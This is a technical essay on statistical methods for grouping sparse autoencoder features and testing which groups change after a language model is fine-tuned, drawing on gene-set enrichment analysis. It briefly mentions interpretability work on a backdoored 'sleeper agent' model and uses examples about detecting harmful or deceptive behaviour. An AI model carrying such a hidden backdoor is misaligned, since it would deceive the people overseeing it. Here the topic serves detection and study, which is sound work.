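The closest imitation of GO is a fixed taxonomy. The analyst writes a list of categories with definitions, which could be seven broad categories or several hundred narrow ones, and a language model assigns each feature to a category based on its label. The language model must not see the change scores, and it must be allowed to answer "none of these". Another laboratory can apply the same taxonomy to a different dictionary, which makes results roughly comparable across studies. Features in the same group are only known to have labels that fit the same category. Categories that are too broad can also hide a real change. If fine-tuning affects six features about drug dosages, the result for a "medicine" category with 400 features will barely change.

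An analyst without a taxonomy can cluster the labels instead. An embedding model converts each label into a vector, so that labels with similar meanings get similar vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups the features whose labels have similar vectors. The analyst has little control over which kind of similarity determines the groups. A feature labeled "questions about German tax law" might join a cluster about Germany, about taxes or about questions. Stock phrases such as "references to" can also put unrelated labels in the same cluster. The analyst also chooses the number of clusters, and a different number gives different groups to test.

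Both methods inherit errors in the labels. Researchers usually check a label by testing whether a second language model can use it to predict where the feature will be active. This is a poor measure of how many relevant passages the feature misses, because labels come from passages where it was active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured the misses directly in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated it and asked for ten new passages of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new passages that activated it.

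They applied this to a dictionary of one million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features whose labels scored at least 0.9 on the usual check, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. A feature labeled "harmful requests" with a sensitivity of 0.2 would miss four out of five harmful requests. Poor test passages don't seem to explain the low sensitivity. In a blind comparison, human judges rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

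The 82 features are only 6% of the total, but the test covered only the easier cases. Tian and colleagues kept only features that were active at least 15 times in two million tokens and that stayed active when the passages were shortened. This filter removed 79% of the features they sampled from the million-feature dictionaries and 51% of those from dictionaries of 65,000. Among the remaining features, average sensitivity was still lower in the larger dictionaries, at 0.85–0.87 compared with 0.92–0.94. They also found that adding the automatic label to the instructions made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general. Such labels are a particular problem for grouping because they put narrow features into broad categories.

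Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that even a correct label describes the text in which a feature is active, not the feature's effect on the model's computation. They looked at which output tokens each feature makes more likely. On average, only 24–26% of the features in the Gemma 2 dictionaries promoted a coherent set of tokens, such as variants of the word "trust". The exact share depends on their cut-offs, which they set so that half of the features in one chosen layer would pass each of three criteria. Whatever the cut-offs, a feature can influence where the next layer gets its information without promoting any identifiable word, and its label then reveals little about what it does.

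### Grouping without labels

Features with similar directions add similar content to the model's activations, so an analyst can group them by cosine similarity. The 10 to 200 features that Bricken and colleagues had to switch off together in their sleeper agent were such a group. Features with similar directions also tend to activate similarly. When Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 dictionaries, the cosine similarity between two features explained 87% of the variation in how similar their activations were, at least for cosines above 0.5. The cut-off for grouping features is less certain, since Leask and colleagues chose 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 after exploring the data.

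Leask and colleagues also developed a method that lets groups overlap, as gene sets do. They trained a second, smaller SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It learned 2,304 components and described each feature with about four of them. Grouping the features that share a component would give about 85 features per group on average (49,152 × 4 / 2,304), close to the 106 genes in the oxidative phosphorylation set. Some of the results are sensible and others odd. For example, the feature for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The components capture only 55% of the variation in the directions, so groups made this way would miss much of that variation.

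Cao, Do and Thai (2026) explain in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* that comparing feature directions works well only for neighboring layers, because dictionaries for different layers learn to reconstruct different distributions of activations. They instead represent each feature by the model's states at the tokens where it is most active, weighted by activation strength. The distance between two features is the least total movement needed to turn one weighted set of states into the other. In their tests, this method matched features more accurately than comparing directions or using a language model. A similar method would probably suit an analyst who wants groups that span several layers.

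Another option is to group features that are active on the same tokens. Kendiukhov did this for the two gene models with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(i, j) = log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

P(i) is the share of tokens on which feature i is active, and P(i, j) is the share on which features i and j are both active. If two features are each active on 1% of tokens and together on 0.5%, the PMI is log₂(0.005/0.0001), or about 5.6, so they coincide 50 times as often as independent features would. An algorithm then finds clusters of features with many strong links. In Geneformer, it found 6 to 12 clusters per layer, including ones for DNA replication, metabolism and the immune system. The clusters average about 585 features, so they are more useful for a first overview than for identifying precise themes.

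Features in the same group occur in the same contexts, but they don't necessarily have the same function. A feature for legal vocabulary and one for long sentences will often be active together because contracts contain both. Kendiukhov's results are a reason not to infer more from such patterns. When compared with laboratory data on which genes respond to the loss of a regulator gene, only 3 of 48 regulators had feature responses specific to their known targets. PMI is also unreliable for rare features, because one or two coincidences can produce a high value.

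The remaining method groups features by the words associated with them, without needing a language model to write labels. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, estimate a probability distribution over 5,000 words for each feature, fitting these distributions so that the features active in a document predict its words. A separate background distribution accounts for words that are common across documents. They then average the word vectors of each feature's most probable words, weighted by probability, and cluster the averages into any number of groups.

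To test whether the merged topics make sense, they gave a language model five of a topic's top words plus one word from another topic and asked it to find the intruder. It succeeded 54% of the time with 50 topics and 40% with 500, where guessing would give 17%. This was better than all eight other topic models they tested, but the language model still missed the intruder more than half the time at 500 topics, so groups that fine may be hard to name. Their dictionaries came from embeddings of whole documents, and the method may do worse on features that respond to single tokens. It will also miss behaviors that have no vocabulary of their own, such as refusal, since a polite refusal and a polite answer about the same chemical share most of their words.

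A fixed taxonomy is probably best for a first analysis of a fine-tuned model, because its groups have names and other people can reuse them. Groups based on feature directions or shared activity are a useful second check, since errors in the labels don't affect them. If a "medicine" category changes but none of the label-free groups that contain many of its features change, the analyst should check the labels before reporting medicine as a theme.

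### Why group sizes depend on the dictionary

All of these methods can group only the features that the dictionary contains. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest features in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The other 879 were versions of features in the smaller dictionary, so doubling the dictionary's size doesn't double every group.

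Feature splitting happens when one broad feature becomes several narrow ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a dictionary with one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". They detect such splits by checking whether a classifier that uses one feature to recognize the letter improves noticeably when given a second.

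Suppose a dictionary of 1,000 features has 20 in its "medicine" group, one of which covers dosages. Fine-tuning makes the model discuss dosages more but changes nothing else in medicine. In a larger dictionary, the dosage feature splits into 12 features for different drugs, while the other 19 do not split.

| | Smaller dictionary | Larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the "medicine" group | 20 | 31 |
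| Changed features in the group | 1 | 12 |
| Share of the group that changed | 5% | 39% |
| Share of the whole dictionary that changed | 5% | 5% |

Medicine features appear to change at exactly the average rate with the smaller dictionary, but with the larger one they change almost eight times as often as expected from the rest of the dictionary, even though the language model is the same.

Larger dictionaries can also merge concepts, as in Leask and colleagues' example of colored shapes. The small dictionary has three color features and three shape features, while the large one has nine features, one for each combination of color and shape. If fine-tuning strengthens "blue", one color feature and no shape features change in the small dictionary. In the large dictionary, "blue circle", "blue square" and "blue triangle" all change. All nine features in the large dictionary belong to both the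 color group and the shape group, so the two groups are identical and no test can show which of them changed.

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because a feature keeps its label but stops responding to some of the cases the label covers. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature in a Gemma 2 2B dictionary that was active on most tokens starting with "s". It was inactive on "short", where a feature specific to that word was active instead. When they switched off the "short" feature, the model became much worse at naming the first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect once they had removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, so the "short" feature was supplying first-letter information that the general feature supplied for most other "s" tokens.

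The sparsity penalty causes this. Representing "short" properly takes two active features, one for the word and one for its first letter. A dictionary can activate only one by including the letter's direction in the word's direction and keeping the general first-letter feature off for that word, and it still reconstructs the activation perfectly. In a simulation with four true features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but it learned the absorbed version when one feature occurred only with another. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, with more in larger and sparser ones. *Tree SAE*, a 2026 attempt to learn hierarchies of features directly, still follows their procedure for measuring both splitting and absorption.

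Most grouping methods fail when one feature absorbs another. A language model that sorts features by label would put "short" under size or length, not spelling. Grouping by shared activity would separate the "short" feature from the "starts with S" feature because the two are never active on the same token. Grouping by direction would also separate them, since their cosine similarity is 0.12, below the 0.4 that Leask and colleagues require for Gemma 2. If fine-tuning changed how the model handles first letters, a "spelling" group would miss the part of the change that occurs in features for individual words.

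Two precautions would catch many of the errors, though nobody has a complete fix. One is to repeat the analysis with a dictionary of a different size and trust only the groups that stand out both times. The other is to merge features with nearly identical directions and count each merged set once, which would limit the weight of the 12 dosage features if their directions are close enough.

### Groups that guarantee their own result

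Clustering only the features that changed and then testing those clusters on the same data is circular, and it can produce what looks like overwhelming evidence from pure noise. Clustering the changed features without the rest of the dictionary is harmless as a way to get ideas.

Suppose fine-tuning changed nothing, and the change scores of 1,000 features differ only because the prompts were a random sample. The analyst clusters the 50 features with the highest scores into five groups of ten, then tests whether each group contains more top-scoring features than expected. All ten features in every group are in the top 5%, because the analyst selected them for their high scores. For a group of ten fixed in advance, the probability of this is below one in ten trillion. The analyst therefore reports five false themes as highly significant.

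A milder version is more common and harder to spot. The analyst reads the top 50 labels, notices three about mockery, and collects every mockery feature in the dictionary to test as a group. The group includes features that didn't change, so the result is no longer guaranteed. It is still biased, because the analyst would have tested a different theme if noise had pushed three cooking features into the top 50 instead.

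The simplest remedy is to group all the features in the dictionary before computing any change scores. Grouping by label or direction is safe as long as the person or program doing it can't see the scores. Groups based on shared activity should be built from text other than the prompts used in the comparison, because an unusual prompt could otherwise both put features in the same group and raise their scores. The analyst can then save the groups with a version number, as GO does, and reuse them for the next model.

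When the changed features suggest groups that nobody had thought of, the analyst can instead split the prompts in two. One half is used to find the changed features and cluster them, and the other to compute new scores and test the clusters. In the example with no real change, a cluster of ten would then contain on average half a feature from the new top 5%, which is the number expected by chance. All tokens of a prompt, and all rewordings of it, must stay in the same half. Using half the prompts makes the noise in each score about 1.4 times as large.

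### Uneven labels and features without any

A fixed catalogue prevents circular tests, but it reflects what people chose to study. *Pathway Analysis Interpretation in the Multi-Omic Era* reports that one human gene, which codes for a much-studied growth factor, appears in more than 1,000 GO sets, while another appears in two. It found 611 protein-coding genes in no set at all, so an analysis that relies on GO leaves them out. *pyPAGE*, a method meant to correct for this bias, found that the number of sets per gene roughly follows a power law, with a few genes in many sets and most in few.

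The gaps don't reflect importance. Maertens, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Functionally Enigmatic Genes in Cancer*, found no evidence that the number of publications on a gene tracks any objective measure of its significance. They also found that poorly studied genes differ systematically from the rest; for instance, they are more often specific to primates. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri (2018), in *Gene annotation bias impedes biomedical research*, argue that the bias sustains itself because researchers choose genes for follow-up experiments from the enriched sets, so well-annotated genes attract more study than genes with stronger data. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* reports that the bias has stayed high over time.

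Automatic labeling avoids part of this problem, since a program can label every feature in a dictionary with about the same amount of compute. Label quality still varies, because features that respond often, and to something visible in a short passage, are easier to describe than features that are rare or depend on a long context. The people who write taxonomies also add their own bias. A safety researcher may write ten categories for kinds of deception and one for cooking, which gives deception more chances to appear in the results.

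The results should include the number of changed features that have no usable label. If 500 features changed and 300 of them have no reliable label, themes based on labels can describe at most 40% of the changed features. Tests of labeled groups should exclude unlabeled features from both the changed features and the background they are compared with, because unlabeled features could not have been assigned to any of those groups.

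Unlabeled features can still enter groups that don't need labels. In Geneformer, clusters of features that activate together covered 96–99.5% of the features in each layer, nearly twice the share that matched any database. An unlabeled feature in a cluster of mostly medical features may well relate to medicine, although that is only a guess. If a cluster changes strongly and has hardly any labeled members, the analyst can steer with its features and read what the model writes.

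## Counting changed features in a group

Once the groups are fixed and every feature has a score, the simplest test is to count how many features on the list of changed features belong to a group. The analyst then calculates how often a random list of the same length would contain at least as many. Biologists call this an over-representation test. Ziemann, Schroeter and Bora (2024), in *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis*, trace it to 1999 and attribute its popularity to convenience, since a researcher can paste a list of genes into a website and get results almost instantly. The result depends heavily on which features the analyst compares the list with.

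### The two-by-two table

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on bad advice and compares it with the base model using a frozen dictionary of 65,536 features. On the test prompts, 12,000 features are active in at least one of the two models, and 600 of them increase by more than a cut-off the analyst chose beforehand. The analyst has built two groups of features without looking at the scores. The "advice" group has 1,000 features, of which 400 are active and 30 increase by more than the cut-off. The "villain speech" group, which covers how villains talk in fiction, has 60 features, of which 50 are active and 15 increase by more than the cut-off.

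The test needs only four counts, shown here for villain speech:

| Active features | In the group | Not in the group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increased | 15 | 585 | 600 |
| Did not increase | 35 | 11,365 | 11,400 |
| Total | 50 | 11,950 | 12,000 |

Of all active features, 5% increased, so 50 features chosen at random would include 2.5 increased ones on average. The group has 15, so its enrichment is 6. The advice group has 400 features, of which 20 would be expected to increase by chance. In fact 30 increased, so its enrichment is 1.5.

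The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of such a result by chance. Let N be the number of features in the comparison, K the number that increased, n the size of the group and k the number of increased features in it. If the n features were a random draw, the probability of finding k or more increased ones among them would be

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, n − i) / C(N, n), summed over i from k to the smaller of n and K

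C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts every possible group of n features, and the numerator counts the groups with exactly i increased features. The one-sided Fisher's exact test is the same calculation. The p-value is about 0.017 for advice and about one in 90 million for villain speech.

A rougher measure is the distance from the expected count in standard deviations, z. The standard deviation is

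√(n × K/N × (1 − K/N) × (N − n)/(N − 1))

which is 4.3 for advice and 1.5 for villain speech. The z-scores are therefore about 2.3 and 8. Both calculations treat features as independent draws, so correlation between features makes the evidence weaker than these numbers suggest.

### Which features belong in the background

The 12,000 active features are the background list in this example. An analyst in a hurry might use the whole dictionary instead, and the results would look much more impressive:

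| Group | Background list | Expected | Observed | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Whole dictionary | 9.2 | 30 | 3.3 |
| Advice | Active features | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Villain speech | Whole dictionary | 0.55 | 15 | 27 |
| Villain speech | Active features | 2.5 | 15 | 6 |

The larger numbers are misleading because a feature that is inactive in both models has a change score of zero and can't be among the 600. The groups also differ in how many of their features the prompts activate. If the prompts mostly ask for advice, they will activate many advice features. The prompts here activate 40% of the advice features, compared with 18% of the whole dictionary.

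If fine-tuning had no particular effect on advice and the 600 increased features were a random selection from the active ones, the advice group would still contain about 20 of them. The expected count based on the whole dictionary is 9.2, so the group would have an enrichment of 2.2 and a z-score of 3.6. The analyst would therefore report an advice theme for almost any fine-tuned model tested on these prompts.

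The inflated enrichment is the product of two ratios. The first is how much more often the prompts activate features in the group than features in general. The second is how much more often the group's active features increased than active features in general, and only this ratio reflects fine-tuning. For advice, the ratios are 2.2 and 1.5, which multiply to 3.3. For villain speech, they are 4.55 and 6.

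The background must include features that are active in either model, even if they are inactive in the other. Keeping only those active in the base model would leave out features that fine-tuning switched on, which may be the most interesting ones. This rule is still slightly too strict, because it excludes features that stayed inactive in both models but could in principle have become active. The exclusion matters little if most of the 12,000 features were already active in the base model, which the analyst can check.

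A minimum level of activity is also useful, because a feature that is active on a single token can hardly show a reliable change. Common rules for gene data require an average of ten reads (detected RNA fragments) per sample, or ten reads in at least half the samples. An equivalent rule could require a feature to be active on at least ten tokens in one of the models. This would reduce one bias, but frequently active features would still be favored because they reach the cut-off for counting as changed more easily than rare ones.

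The right background also depends on the change score. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, accept the whole genome as the background for studies of inherited variants, because such studies can detect a variant in any gene. Similarly, a score that compares the lengths of a feature's two directions in a crosscoder is defined for every feature, whether or not the test prompts activate it. The right background for this score is the whole dictionary, except for features that are never active on any text. Such features can be rare, as in Kendiukhov's dictionaries for Geneformer, where at most 70 of the 4,608 features in a layer stayed inactive on 100,000 test positions.

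### How much the background matters in genomics

The invented numbers are close to those in real gene studies. Databases list about 78,000 human genes, including many that do not code for proteins. RNA sequencing, a newer alternative to microarrays, usually detects only 12,000 to 20,000 in any one tissue. In *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026) tested how the choice of background affects results for leukemia cells treated with a drug. With the detected genes as the background, 207 pathways were significant. With all annotated genes, another 601 became significant, so about three quarters of the longer list was significant only because the background was wrong.

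The wrong background can produce the same extra pathways repeatedly, which makes the error harder to notice. In 100 simulations, some gene sets were false positives every time, including sets related to cancer. A cancer researcher could easily mistake such a result for a discovery. The same error can occur with features, because prompts designed to reveal harmful behavior activate features about harm in both models.

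Wijesooriya and colleagues took a random sample of articles from 2019 and found 235 enrichment analyses in 186 of them. Of the 197 that used an over-representation test, only 8 described an appropriate background gene list. Most of the others did not define one, so the survey can't show how many used the wrong genes. Some probably used a suitable list without reporting it.

To measure the possible damage, the same team analyzed seven sequencing datasets with both backgrounds. The number of gene sets significant with both, divided by the number significant with either, averaged 0.44. The choice of background affected the results more than leaving out the correction for multiple tests did. The team also scored a sample of 1,630 analyses for quality and found no clear relationship between the scores and journal rank or citation count, so peer review at well-known journals does not seem to catch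 these problems.

### Features that belong to no group

Many programs silently shorten the background list by removing every gene that is in none of the catalogue's sets. Ziemann and colleagues found this behavior in 9 of the 15 tools they checked, although some of the nine have a setting to avoid it. The effect is largest with small catalogues such as KEGG, whose sets cover only 2,727 genes. Unlike using the whole genome as the background, this error hides real results. When the team kept the missing genes, the number of significant sets rose by 31–94% in six of seven datasets. In the seventh, significant Gene Ontology terms rose from 8 to 54.

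In the constructed example, suppose 4,000 of the 12,000 active features belong to no group, and only 80 of these increased. Removing the ungrouped features leaves 8,000, of which 520, or 6.5%, increased. The expected count for advice rises from 20 to 26, and the group's enrichment falls from 1.5 to 1.15. If the ungrouped features had increased at the same 5% rate as active features overall, removing them would not have changed the enrichment.

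For language models, the analysis should keep an ungrouped feature if a language model classified its label as "none of these", since that feature is outside every group. Features without a usable label still belong in neither the background nor the list of changed features. Gene catalogues can't easily make this distinction, because a missing annotation may only mean that nobody has studied the gene.

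### Choosing the list of changed features

The 600 features in the example all increased. Features that decreased need a separate test, because combining the two lists can hide a change in one direction. Suppose another 600 active features decreased, including 2 from villain speech. The combined list contains 10% of the active features, so we would expect it to include 5 from this group, but it includes 17. The enrichment falls from 6 to 3.4, even though the same 15 villain speech features increased.

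Bora and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in their leukemia data. The combined list gave 82% fewer significant results than the separate lists and revealed no pathway that the separate lists had missed. They explain that genes in a pathway usually respond together, so most affected pathways change mainly in one direction. This may be less true of features. If fine-tuning makes a model more casual, a group for tone could contain slang features that increased and formal ones that decreased, and only the combined test might detect the change. All three tests are therefore worth running, as long as the correction for multiple tests counts all of them.

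A longer list of changed features also lowers the maximum enrichment, N/K, which a group reaches when all its features have changed. With 600 changed features out of 12,000, the maximum is 20. If the analyst lowers the cut-off until 6,000 features count as changed, the maximum falls to 2, and villain speech can't stand out much even if all its features increased.

A very short list has the opposite problem, because even a large enrichment can fail to reach significance. With only 60 changed features, the expected count for villain speech is 0.25. Finding 3 would be a 12-fold enrichment, but the p-value would be about 0.002, which is too high after correcting for a few hundred groups. Ziemann and colleagues advise caution whenever three or fewer changed genes fall in a set, because one mistaken assignment could change the conclusion.

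In Bora and colleagues' data, the best list length was 700–900 genes, or 5–9% of those detected. This is only a rough guide, because it comes from one dataset and they measured success mostly by the number of significant pathways. They point out that the genes on the list don't all have to be individually significant. If none are, they cite a rule of taking the top 1%. The enrichment test still needs its own correction for multiple tests, and the analyst must choose the cut-off before seeing the group results. Trying ten cut-offs and reporting the one with the most striking theme would bring back the false positives that the test is supposed to prevent.

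Any cut-off also discards information about how much each feature changed. A feature that increased by slightly less than the cut-off counts as unchanged, and all features above the cut-off count equally.

### Testing hundreds of groups

If an analyst tests all 300 groups in a taxonomy and fine-tuning had no special effect on any of them, about five would still have a p-value at or below the 0.017 found for advice. So advice is not a credible theme on this evidence alone. Villain speech remains significant after its p-value is multiplied by 300 to correct for the number of tests.

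Bora and colleagues simulated the problem with random lists of genes. Without a correction, an average of 10.4 Reactome pathways had a p-value below 0.01. When they controlled the false discovery rate at the same level, the average was 0.02. In the 2019 articles, Wijesooriya and colleagues found any such correction described in only 119 of the 221 analyses that used a statistical test.

Software can also get the correction wrong by counting too few tests. Some programs ignore every group that contains none of the changed genes, even though finding no overlap is also a test result. Suppose 180 of the 300 groups contain none of the 600 increased features. A program that counts only the other 120 would use a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/120, or about 0.0004, instead of the correct 0.05/300, or about 0.0002. Ziemann and colleagues found this error in 5 of their 15 tools. It had little effect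 with lists of 2,000 genes but changed many results with lists shorter than 500, especially if the gene sets were also small. Feature analysis is vulnerable to this error because the lists of changed features may be short and narrow groups are common.

In simulated data with known answers, correcting this error raised the share of reported sets that were real by 11.7%, but lowered the share of real sets that the test found by 16.6%. An analyst looking for dangerous behavior might accept more false alarms to miss fewer real changes. In that case, openly setting a looser false discovery rate is better than relying on a program that miscounts.

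Sorting the surviving groups by p-value favors large, general ones. Suppose a group has 4,000 active features, of which 300 increased. Its enrichment is 1.5, the same as the advice group's, but its z-score is almost 9, higher than that of the villain speech group. A slight tendency can be very unlikely to occur by chance when it extends across thousands of features. Bora and colleagues recommend removing the groups that fail the false discovery rate threshold and then sorting the rest by enrichment. This would put villain speech first, which is also the more specific lead to follow up.

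### Category shares in studies of fine-tuning

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a formal enrichment test to groups of features that changed in fine-tuning. In related work, Kendiukhov's comparison of features with gene databases used enrichment tests, but it counted genes, not features. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) uses the hypergeometric distribution to find features that are active in more of the protein sequences with a certain property than in a comparison set. It tests 16,384 features individually and requires a false discovery rate of at most 0.001 and a minimum effect size. A similar test on answers from a base model and a fine-tuned model could produce a list of changed features, but grouping them would be a separate step.

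Studies of fine-tuned language models have instead reported the share of changed features in each category. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) examines a chat version of Gemma 2 9B and a variant trained further with SimPO, a method that teaches a model to favor the answers people prefer. A crosscoder trained on these two models had no features exclusive to either, so the team trained one crosscoder on the base model and the chat model and another on the base model and the SimPO model. They had Claude 3 Opus describe the features exclusive to each tuned model and sort them into 30 categories, then compared the categories' shares.

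They report that SimPO increased instruction-following by 151.7% and safety mechanisms by 32.8%, and reduced hallucination detection by 68.5%. The published shares fit totals of 112 features for the chat model and 89 for the SimPO model, which gives these counts:

| Category | Chat model | SimPO model | Reported change | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 2 of 112 | 4 of 89 | +151.7% | 0.24 |
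| Safety and moderation | 18 of 112 | 19 of 89 | +32.8% | 0.22 |
| Hallucination detection | 4 of 112 | 1 of 89 | −68.5% | 0.26 |

The p-values, from Fisher's exact test on these counts, mean that differences of this size would be common if both lists were random samples from the same pool. With 30 categories, a few large percentage changes are to be expected. Comparing two lists helps because a category that is common in every dictionary should be common in both lists and roughly cancel out. But each crosscoder learned its own dictionary, so the cancellation isn't guaranteed. The categories also came from the SimPO model's features, so they may fit that list better.

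Chopra's study of four fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B has no second list to compare with. For each version, it keeps enough of the main directions of change to explain 90% of the variation, up to 50 directions. It then shifts 500 of the original activations along each direction and counts the feature flips. It flags a direction if its flip rate is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If no direction qualifies, it uses the five with the most flips. For each flagged direction, it takes the ten features that flip most often. GPT-5.4-mini then sorts their labels into seven categories: persona, structure, code, reasoning, safety, multilingual and "collateral" (unrelated content).

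A main finding is that fine-tuning disrupts code features even in tasks that involve no programming. At layer 22, code was the largest category of flipped features for both the logical inference task (4 of 10, or 40%) and the math task (5 of 20, or 25%). Chopra suggests that fine-tuning reuses code features as general scaffolding for structure.

The study does not report what share of the dictionary concerns code, so the number of code features expected by chance is unknown. If the share were 10%, the probability of finding 4 or more code features among 10 random ones would be about 1%. If it were 30%, the probability would be 35%. A high share is plausible because the category also covers web markup, technical terms and documentation. Code was the largest category at layer 22 for the tool-calling task too (13 of 50), and a dictionary with many code features would produce this pattern across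 unrelated tasks. Bora and colleagues list reporting a category's share of a group without its background frequency as one of ten common mistakes.

The results for the "collateral" category have the same problem. GPT-5.4-mini's instructions are to use it for any feature that seems unrelated to what an assistant does, and a dictionary built from general text has many of those. At layer 22, the collateral share for the safety-trained model fell from 40% to 20% to 10% as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to 262,000 features. Chopra suggests that larger dictionaries separate concepts better. But those percentages are only 4, 2 and 1 out of 10, and the category's share of each dictionary may also have changed.

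The study also claims that safety training, unlike the other tasks, acts mainly on early layers. For safety training, it reports 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, a ratio of 3, while the other three tasks have ratios of 1 or less. But the method takes exactly ten features per flagged direction, and it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The ratio is therefore the ratio of flagged directions, and the number of features that flipped in each layer can affect it only through the flagging. The same is true of the other tasks. For example, the tool-calling model has 10 flipped features at layer 7 from one direction and 50 at layer 22 from five.

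Even the three flagged directions are probably a product of the method. Three directions can all be more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average only if there are at least ten directions. The method is unlikely to have kept that many, because it stopped adding directions once they explained 90% of the variation, and the leading direction alone explained 89.3% at layer 7. If it kept only three, none could have qualified, since the largest of three numbers is at most 1.41 standard deviations above their mean. The fallback rule would then have returned all three. The count was also three for every dictionary size, as we would expect if this explanation is correct.

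Chopra's direct comparison of feature activations doesn't support the claim either. For the safety-trained model, the cosine similarity between old and new feature activations was 0.898 at layer 7 and 0.707 at layer 22, so the later layer changed much more. The math model had almost the same values, 0.894 and 0.708. Only 2 of the 40 flipped features in the safety-trained model were in the safety category, both at layer 7.

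The missing comparison for the categories would be easy to add. Chopra's pipeline already retrieves and sorts labels automatically, so it could do the same for a few hundred random features that are active on the same tokens at the same layer. If 12% of those concerned code, the expected count among ten flipped features would be 1.2, and a reader could judge whether 4 was surprising. The instructions to GPT-5.4-mini would need to change, because they currently describe the features as coming from a study of fine-tuning and ask which goal of fine-tuning best explains each one. This could influence how the model sorts ambiguous labels. For a fair comparison, it should sort the flipped and random features in one mixed batch, with no indication of which are which.

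## Scoring the whole ranked list of changes

A cut-off is worst at detecting a small shift shared by many members of a group, the kind of change that led biologists to group genes. Suppose the change scores of 12,000 active features follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the analyst counts the top 5% as changed. If fine-tuning raised the score of each of the 100 features in one group by 0.4, about 11 of them would pass the cut-off, compared with an expected 5. The p-value would be about 0.01, which isn't significant after correcting for 300 groups.

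The mean score of the same 100 features is about 0.4. If the features are independent, the mean varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the p-value is about 0.00003, which is still significant after the correction. The result differs from that of the over-representation test because the mean includes the scores of the other 89 features, which the over-representation test counts as unchanged.

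Ranked-list tests use every score. The best known is gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA), in the version that Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues published in *Gene set enrichment analysis* (2005). When they applied an over-representation test to the 2003 diabetes data, the oxidative phosphorylation set had a p-value of 0.08 and a false discovery rate of 50%. With GSEA, the values were 0.008 and 4%. The finding mostly failed to replicate, so this comparison is evidence only that GSEA is more sensitive.

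### The running-sum score

GSEA needs a change score r for each of the N features in the list, a group of n features fixed in advance, and an exponent p that controls the weighting. It then takes five steps:

1. Rank all features from the largest increase to the largest decrease.
2. Go down the list with a running sum that starts at zero. At each feature in the group, add |r|^p divided by the total of |r|^p over the whole group.
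3. At each feature outside the group, subtract 1/(N − n).
4. Take the value of the running sum where it is farthest from zero. This is the enrichment score, and it is positive if the group is concentrated near the top of the list and negative if it is concentrated near the bottom.
5. Repeat the calculation on shuffled data, usually 1,000 times, and divide the enrichment score by the average size of the shuffled scores with the same sign. This gives the normalized enrichment score.

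The additions and the subtractions each total 1, so the running sum always ends at zero. Each group member adds the same amount when p = 0, and an amount proportional to its change score when p = 1, the standard setting.

For example, a ranked list of ten features might contain two overlapping groups of three. The "mockery" features are at ranks 1, 3 and 4, and the "slang" features are at ranks 1, 3 and 8. In the unweighted version, each feature in the group being scored adds 1/3 and every other feature subtracts 1/7.

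| Rank | Change score | Mockery, unweighted | Mockery, weighted | Slang, unweighted | Slang, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.69 | **0.52** | **0.78** |
| 4 | 1.0 | **0.86** | **0.86** | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 7 | −0.1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.05 | 0.21 |
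| 8 | −0.4 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 9 | −0.8 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 10 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The enrichment scores are in bold. Weighting doesn't change the score for mockery, because the running sum peaks at the group's last member, where the additions total 1 with any weights. It raises the score for slang from 0.52 to 0.78, because two of the slang features rose strongly and the third, which hardly changed, gets little weight.

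Weighting was the main change from the version Mootha's team used in 2003. In the unweighted version, a group clustered in the middle of the list, where the features changed least, could score well because the running sum falls a long way before it reaches the group's first member. When Subramanian and colleagues compared cells from men and women, one set of immune genes had a p-value of 0.023 without weighting and 0.54 with it.

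Weighting also helps groups like slang, in which only some members respond. The paper's *Supporting Text* describes a set of 40 genes that p53, a tumor-suppressing protein, is known to activate. In cancer cells with working p53, the set was significant only with weighting, because many of its genes were near the top of the list but others were scattered. The researchers recommend p = 1 for nearly all uses. A value below 1 penalizes groups whose members don't move together, and a value above 1 may suit large groups in which only a few members are expected to respond.

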